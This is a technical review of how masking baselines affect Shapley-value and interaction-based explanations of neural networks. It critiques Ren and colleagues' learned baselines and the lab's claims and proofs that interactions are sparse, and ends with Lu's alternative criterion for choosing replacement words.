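| Variable | True score by the paper's rule | SHAP as printed | SHAP recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.014 | −2.62 × (0 − 0.7) = 1.83 |
| x3 | −5 | −0.011 | −5 × (1 − 0.7) = −1.50 |
| x7 | −4.23 | −0.010 | −4.23 × (1 − 0.7) = −1.27 |

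The printed values are about 128 times too small, and the SHAP rows in the paper's two other examples have the same error. Ren and colleagues call the score of −0.010 for x7 obviously incorrect, and it is, but because of the calculation rather than marginal masking. They also object that SHAP ranks x1 above x7, which it still does after the correction, with scores of 1.83 and 1.27. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on the question being asked. x1 does more to set this input apart from an average one, because its value of 0 is unusual while x7's value of 1 is normal.

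They also object that every other method gives x6 a positive score even though its coefficient is −1.98. But x6 is multiplied by (x4 − 0.94), and x4 is always 0 or 1. When x4 is 0, switching x6 on raises the output by 1.86, and when x4 is 1, it lowers the output by 0.12. For this input, the score of x6 is negative only if the baseline for x4 is above 0.88, which means treating an absent x4 as nearly or fully switched on.

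The error may also have affected the accuracy table. Marginal masking and mean masking give identical scores when the variables are independent, the functions are sums of products, and both methods use the same averages. Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from a sample of subsets, should also agree apart from sampling error. Their accuracies were 81%, 73% and 34%. Part of the gap could come from the mean baseline, which was 0.5 in the worked examples although the stated average is 0.7. Scores that are far too small would also pass the 0.01 test whenever the true score is zero, which could have raised SHAP's accuracy. The ranking of the older methods is therefore unreliable.

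### Digits, incomes and credit

For a test closer to real images, Ren and colleagues built a simple classifier of MNIST digits whose workings they knew. For each digit, it adds up the pixels that are bright in the average image of that digit, and a high total gives that digit a high probability. They reasoned that all these pixels are needed together, so the true Shapley values divide the output equally among them and give zero to the rest. The learned baselines got 96.84% of pixels right, compared with about 93% for zero baselines, mean baselines and SHAP. In a second version, which counts a pixel only if it is also bright in the image being explained, the learned baselines got 90.87% right, almost the same as the 90.86% for zero and mean baselines.

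Most of the 784 pixels have a true score of zero, so a method could reach a high percentage while getting nearly all the important pixels wrong. The ground truth is also doubtful. The output being explained is the log-odds, which in this classifier is 40 times the pixel total minus a constant. The pixels do not interact in this formula, so they have no clearly correct baseline.

On the census data, Ren and colleagues compared the methods by how plausible their scores were. With learned baselines, occupation mattered more than marital status for predicted income, which they found roughly in line with everyday experience. SHAP and SAGE, a related method by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, gave marital status high importance in one example, and in another SAGE gave a large positive score to a capital gain of zero. These may be errors, but a network trained on census records may really rely on marital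 status, and an explanation that left this out would be more misleading because it seemed plausible. On the credit data, the learned baselines gave scores similar to those of SHAP and SAGE, while zero and mean masking gave scores that differed from all three. On both data sets, the search reached nearly the same baselines whether it started from zero or from the average, except for a few variables with more than one solution.

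The image explanations have a similar weakness. On CIFAR-10, scores from learned baselines concentrated on the object, while scores from zero baselines concentrated on the background. This doesn't show that learned baselines explain the classifier better, even though their results look better. Classifiers sometimes use backgrounds, and the comparison included no independent evidence of what this one used.

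### Recovering images from adversarial attacks

The last experiment uses adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. Earlier work from the lab had traced the effect of such changes to abnormal high-order interactions. Ren and colleagues initialised the baseline values with the altered image and minimised L_marginal, expecting the values to move back towards the original image. The table gives the distance from the original before and after this minimisation.

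| Data and network | Altered image | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| MNIST, AlexNet | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

The search undid more than 80% of the change on MNIST with LeNet, but only 7% on CIFAR-10. It is not obvious why the search should work, since L_marginal penalises low-order effects and the attack supposedly works through high-order ones.

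The result also depends on which images went into the loss, which Ren and colleagues do not specify. If the loss used the altered image alone, the baseline started out equal to the input, so the loss was already zero and the search would not have changed the baseline. If it used the original image, the baseline could reach zero loss by copying that image. A baseline that closely resembles the original digit is in any case a strange result for a method meant to put every variable in a no-signal state, because a fully masked image would still show the digit.

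## Masked states in the lab's interaction research, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the lab has used masked samples mainly to study interactions themselves. It claims more broadly that a trained network's output on a given input is close to the sum of a few interactions, which a person could read like a list of rules. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the words "laws", "of" and "motion" in a physics prompt form an interaction that adds 0.41 to a language model's score for the word "acceleration".

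This claim depends heavily on masking. With ten input variables, the Harsanyi dividend uses 1,024 outputs, all but one from masked samples. The output on the original input enters only the interaction that contains all ten variables. A different baseline can therefore change every interaction, even if the network and the input stay the same. The interactions add up to the output under any baseline, so only the claim of sparsity, that few interactions are salient, could turn out false.

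### The evidence for sparsity

The lab's companion paper on sparse concepts found few salient interactions using baselines learned near each variable's average. Li and Zhang reported about 20 to 80 salient interactions per sample in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). They divided each image or 3D object into eight to ten parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike, and treated each part as one variable to keep the number of masked samples manageable.

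The widest survey is by Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of 3D objects, using nine or ten variables per input. Of the 1,024 or 2,048 possible interactions, between 10.2 and 79.1 were salient on average, depending on the model. The 100 strongest interactions predicted the outputs on all masked samples almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). These 100 effects replace 1,024 outputs when the input has ten variables, but only 512 for the 3D objects, which have nine.

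Counts of salient effects from different papers are not directly comparable because the thresholds differ. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues call an effect salient if it exceeds 2% of the average difference between the outputs on the original and fully masked inputs. This threshold changes with the baseline.

### The conditions of the sparsity proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that sparsity follows from ordinary properties of a trained network. (The first author is Qihan Ren; Jie Ren led the papers on baseline values.) The proof uses the average rise in output when m variables are present:

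ū^(m) = E_{|S|=m}[ v(x_S) − v(x_∅) ]

It has three conditions:

- No high orders: no interaction involves more than M variables, where M is less than n.
- Monotonicity: the average output never falls as the number of unmasked variables grows.
- Limited loss of confidence: for some positive constant p, ū^(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū^(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The argument starts from A^(k), the sum of all interactions of order k. A given set of k variables lies inside a random set of m variables with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Each average is therefore a weighted sum of these totals:

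ū^(m) = Σ_k [ C(m,k) / C(n,k) ] · A^(k)

Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero, and the third condition keeps it at or below m^p · ū^(1). Together with the first condition, these limits prevent A^(k) from growing faster than about n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. The last step turns this into a limit on R^(k), the number of interactions of order k with effects of at least τ:

R^(k) ≤ |A^(k)| / (τ · |η^(k)|), where η^(k) = A^(k) / Σ_{|S|=k} |I_S|

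A power of n is far smaller than 2^n when n is large. However, the last step depends on η, the share of the interactions' strength that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. The three conditions allow the effects to cancel almost completely, in which case A^(k) can be small while many interactions are large, and the limit becomes very loose. Quanshi Zhang and colleagues measured a similar ratio in their 2026 version of the argument and found it above 0.1 for 96.6% of samples on language models and 86.9% on image classifiers.

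The second and third conditions describe how the output changes as variables are unmasked, so they can hold for one baseline and fail for another. The table gives the average output of f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1).

| Variables present | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) | Baseline (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-zero interactions, excluding I_∅ | 1 | 1 | 3 |

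With baseline (2, 2), the output falls as variables return, so monotonicity fails. Baseline (1, 0) meets all three conditions, with M = 1 and p = 1. Baseline (0, 0) fails the first condition because its interaction involves both variables, and the third for every p because one variable alone restores none of the output. Yet the lab's criterion selects (0, 0) for this function. The three conditions are therefore not necessary for sparsity, and the criterion can reject a baseline that meets them.

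The conflict extends beyond this example. ū^(1) is the average effect of adding one variable to a fully masked input. The loss functions for learning baselines push such effects towards zero, while the third condition requires ū^(1) to be a reasonable fraction of the full rise.

Qihan Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, with ten words from each sentence as variables. They found p between about 0.9 and 1.5, so unmasking one word restores, on average, at least 3% to 13% of what masking all ten removes. Most sentences also satisfied monotonicity.

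| Model | Sentences with monotonicity | Salient interactions with it | Salient interactions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30 | 66 |

Where monotonicity failed, interactions were still fairly sparse relative to the 1,024 possible, but there were about one and a half to two times as many as where it held. The theoretical limit averaged between 184 and 293, several times the actual count. The percentages probably overstate how often monotonicity holds, because Qihan Ren and colleagues discarded sentences for which masking all ten words lowered the log-odds by less than a set amount, from 1 to 3 depending on the model. If masking all ten words raises the log-odds, the sentence violates monotonicity, so this filter removed some of the failures in advance.

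They also describe networks to which the proof does not apply. One is a small network trained to judge whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones, a task in which every digit matters. Its p was between 9.9 and 19.7.

The 2026 version replaces the first and third conditions with a smoothness condition, which requires that the average output not bend sharply as the number of unmasked variables grows. The second difference of this average must be at most C/n in size, for a constant C. Whether a network meets this condition also depends on the baseline. If the network computes a single product of all n variables and the baseline makes every factor zero, the average stays at zero until the last variable is unmasked, then jumps to its full value. With outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, C would have to be at least n.

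### AND-OR interactions

Another exception in the proof concerns alternatives, where any one of several inputs is enough to produce an effect. Suppose a network recognises sky, and adds 1 to its output, if at least one of ten patches is blue. The Harsanyi dividend describes only effects that need every member of a set, so it breaks this rule into 1,023 interactions, one for each non-empty set of patches. The interaction is +1 if the set has an odd number of patches and −1 if it has an even number.

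Li and Zhang therefore added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one member of a set is present. They split the output on every masked sample into two parts:

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

The two kinds of interaction are then

I_and(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_and(x_T)

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v_or(x_{N∖T})

An optimiser chooses the free parameters γ_T to minimise the total strength of all interactions, Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|. In the sky example, it can assign the whole output to the OR part, leaving a single interaction.

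The formula for I_or is the AND formula with the masked and unmasked states exchanged. "At least one is present" is the opposite of "all are absent", so counting absence as presence turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction with the opposite sign. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* to extend the sparsity proof to OR interactions. Because the exchange also swaps the roles of input and baseline, the proof's conditions must also hold when the original input is treated as the fully masked sample, which the checks on ordinary masked samples do not establish.

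This symmetry makes the number of interactions less informative about the baseline. For f = x1·x2 at the input (0, 0), the baseline (1, 1) produces three AND interactions, with effects of −1 for each variable alone and +1 for the pair. Allowing OR interactions reduces these to a single interaction with an effect of −1. Across all four inputs of zeros and ones, the total for the baseline (1, 1) falls from five to three, while the correct baseline, (0, 0), still has the lowest total, at one.

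### How much sparsity the fitting adds

Some sparsity comes from the extraction method. With ten variables, 2,046 AND and OR effects must reproduce only 1,023 differences from the fully masked output. The method minimises the total strength of the effects, and this minimum can always be reached with at most half of them (1,023) non-zero, even if the outputs are random numbers. The reported averages of 10 to 79 are far lower, so having more effects than differences cannot alone explain them.

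The method also corrects for noise. Each interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so small random errors in the outputs accumulate in high-order interactions. The variance of the error in an interaction of order 10 is 1,024 times that of the error in a single output. The method therefore lets the optimiser shift each output slightly to make the interactions weaker. In 2024, Qihan Ren and colleagues limited the shift to 2% of the difference between the outputs for the original and fully masked inputs. The limit in the 2023 sparsity paper was 4%.

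A 2% shift is small for an output but can be large for an interaction. If all the shifts change the interaction in the same direction, they can change an AND interaction of order 5 by 64% of the output difference, and one of order 10 by more than 20 times that difference. The correction can therefore remove strong high-order interactions that almost cancel in the outputs, whether they come from noise or from the network. The simplified model still closely approximates the network's outputs, but the exact identity no longer justifies it.

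The correction can also hide a slightly wrong baseline. For f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), a baseline of 0.01 for both variables gives an output of 0.01 when one variable is present. This is within the 2% limit, so the surplus interactions can disappear. With a baseline of 0.1, that output is 0.1 and the surplus interactions remain.

Two results suggest that the fitted interactions still reflect the network. For the language models in the table above, Qihan Ren and colleagues counted only AND interactions, with noise removed, and found 29 to 80, so sparsity there did not require OR interactions. In 2024, they applied the same extraction throughout training. Networks with random starting weights had mostly medium-order interactions. Early training removed these and strengthened low-order ones, and later training added higher-order ones again as the networks began to overfit. If the interactions were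 only an artefact of the extraction, they should not change in this way. Neither result isolates the effect of the baseline, because the masking method stayed the same.

### Masking in early layers and word embeddings

In its recent papers, the lab replaces variables inside the network more often than in the raw input. For an image, it masks part of a feature map, a grid of values that an early layer computes from the pixels. For text, it replaces a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside a language model.

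| Data | 2024 study of training | 2026 study of symbolic patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Zero in an early feature map | A fixed vector in an early feature map |
| Text | A [MASK] token | A "no-information" embedding |
| 3D objects | Move points to the centre of their cluster | Move points to the centre of the object |

None of the 2024 baselines came from the 2023 learning method, although Qihan Ren and colleagues cite that method among the lab's achievements. The zero baseline for images is the value the activation function gives to any feature the network does not detect, so it has a clearer meaning than a black pixel. Moving points to the centre of their cluster removes a part's shape but keeps its position, while moving them to the centre of the object removes both.

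In 2026, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues divided each feature map into 25 blocks and chose the ten with the highest average activation as variables. To mask a block, they replaced the values at every location in it with the same vector b*, which has one number for each channel. In describing the procedure, they give no rule for choosing b*, and say only that the text baseline is meant to represent a state with no information. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues describe their text baseline the same way in their study of fine-tuning, and take it from earlier work.

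A vector called a baseline may still carry information, and the 2023 criterion was an attempt to test for this. The choice of baseline matters particularly for fine-tuning, where Junpeng Zhang and colleagues count the interactions that appear and disappear during training. If training changes how the model responds to the baseline vector, interactions can change even when its outputs on complete sentences stay much the same.

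When masking is applied in an early layer, features just outside a masked block still contain some information from inside it, because each location in the feature map that Quanshi Zhang and colleagues use in the image network VGG-16 depends on a square of 14 × 14 pixels. They never mask the other 15 blocks. The language experiments in the sparsity proof similarly masked only ten words in sentences of at least 30. A "fully masked" sample in these studies still contains much of the original input, so the interactions describe the chosen variables in the context of the rest of the input.

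Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace words with a [MASK] token in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They work at Tongji University, though their corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the sparsity proof. They reject zero, mean and blurred baselines for the usual reasons, and argue that a [MASK] token removes a word's meaning without adding artificial signals. That is plausible for a model whose training data often included the token, but a model trained without it may process it as an unfamiliar word.

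The lab has tested whether sparsity depends on some choices other than the baseline. Qihan Ren and colleagues enlarged the image regions that serve as variables from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the interactions stayed sparse. The choice of baseline is a more important assumption, and repeating the count with several baselines would test it. In its 2023 work on learned baselines, the lab did this for only 20 credit samples.

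### A different criterion based on interactions

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, also judges baselines by interactions but reaches a different criterion, without citing the lab's work. Lu worries that a replacement word may itself push the output in one direction. In one example, a classifier correctly labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the contribution of "plot", conditional masking compares sentences with and without it. The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative, but "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability. Because "practice" pushes the model toward the negative label, "plot" appears to count strongly against it.

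Lu analyses this with asymmetric interactions, which measure separately how one set of words changes the contribution of another and how the second changes that of the first. A harmful replacement is one whose interactions push the output towards or away from the predicted label. To reduce them, Lu requires the replacement x_i′ to carry no information about the label y:

p(y | x_i′) = p(y)

Lu's condition resembles the neutral output that Izzo and colleagues require, but applies to one replacement at a time. The lab's criterion instead counts interactions among the original variables. Checking Lu's condition takes much less computation because it doesn't require computing any interactions, but Lu notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a replacement to be uninformative. For example, the word "not" may indicate little on its own about whether a review is positive, but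 it can reverse the meaning of the words around it.

In practice, Lu keeps the random draws of marginal or conditional masking and weights them. The weight Ĥ is the model's uncertainty about the label when it sees only the replacement, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for equal probabilities. This matches the original criterion only when the labels are equally common. For each draw, the contribution of word i becomes

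f_y(with word i) − Ĥ(x_i′) · f_y(with x_i′)

Because the weight applies only to the second term, it also changes scores that should be zero. If a word has no effect and both outputs are 0.8, a weight of 0.5 gives it a contribution of 0.4. The method therefore violates the dummy axiom, and its scores are safer to use for ranking words than for measuring how much each one contributes.

Lu tested the rankings on five text datasets with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, by replacing the top-ranked 10% to 50% of words with padding and measuring the change in the prediction. On BERT, weighting improved both marginal and conditional masking on every dataset, and weighted marginal masking generally did best. Deleting the words gave similar results, so the gain does not depend on padding being a good baseline. The rankings agreed only weakly with a human ranking, and weighting had an inconsistent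 effect on that agreement. On film reviews, it raised the correlation for marginal masking from 0.10 to 0.23, but on spoken commands it lowered the correlation for conditional masking from 0.17 to 0.10. The human rankings came from a single researcher, and the words a person considers important may not be the ones the model uses.
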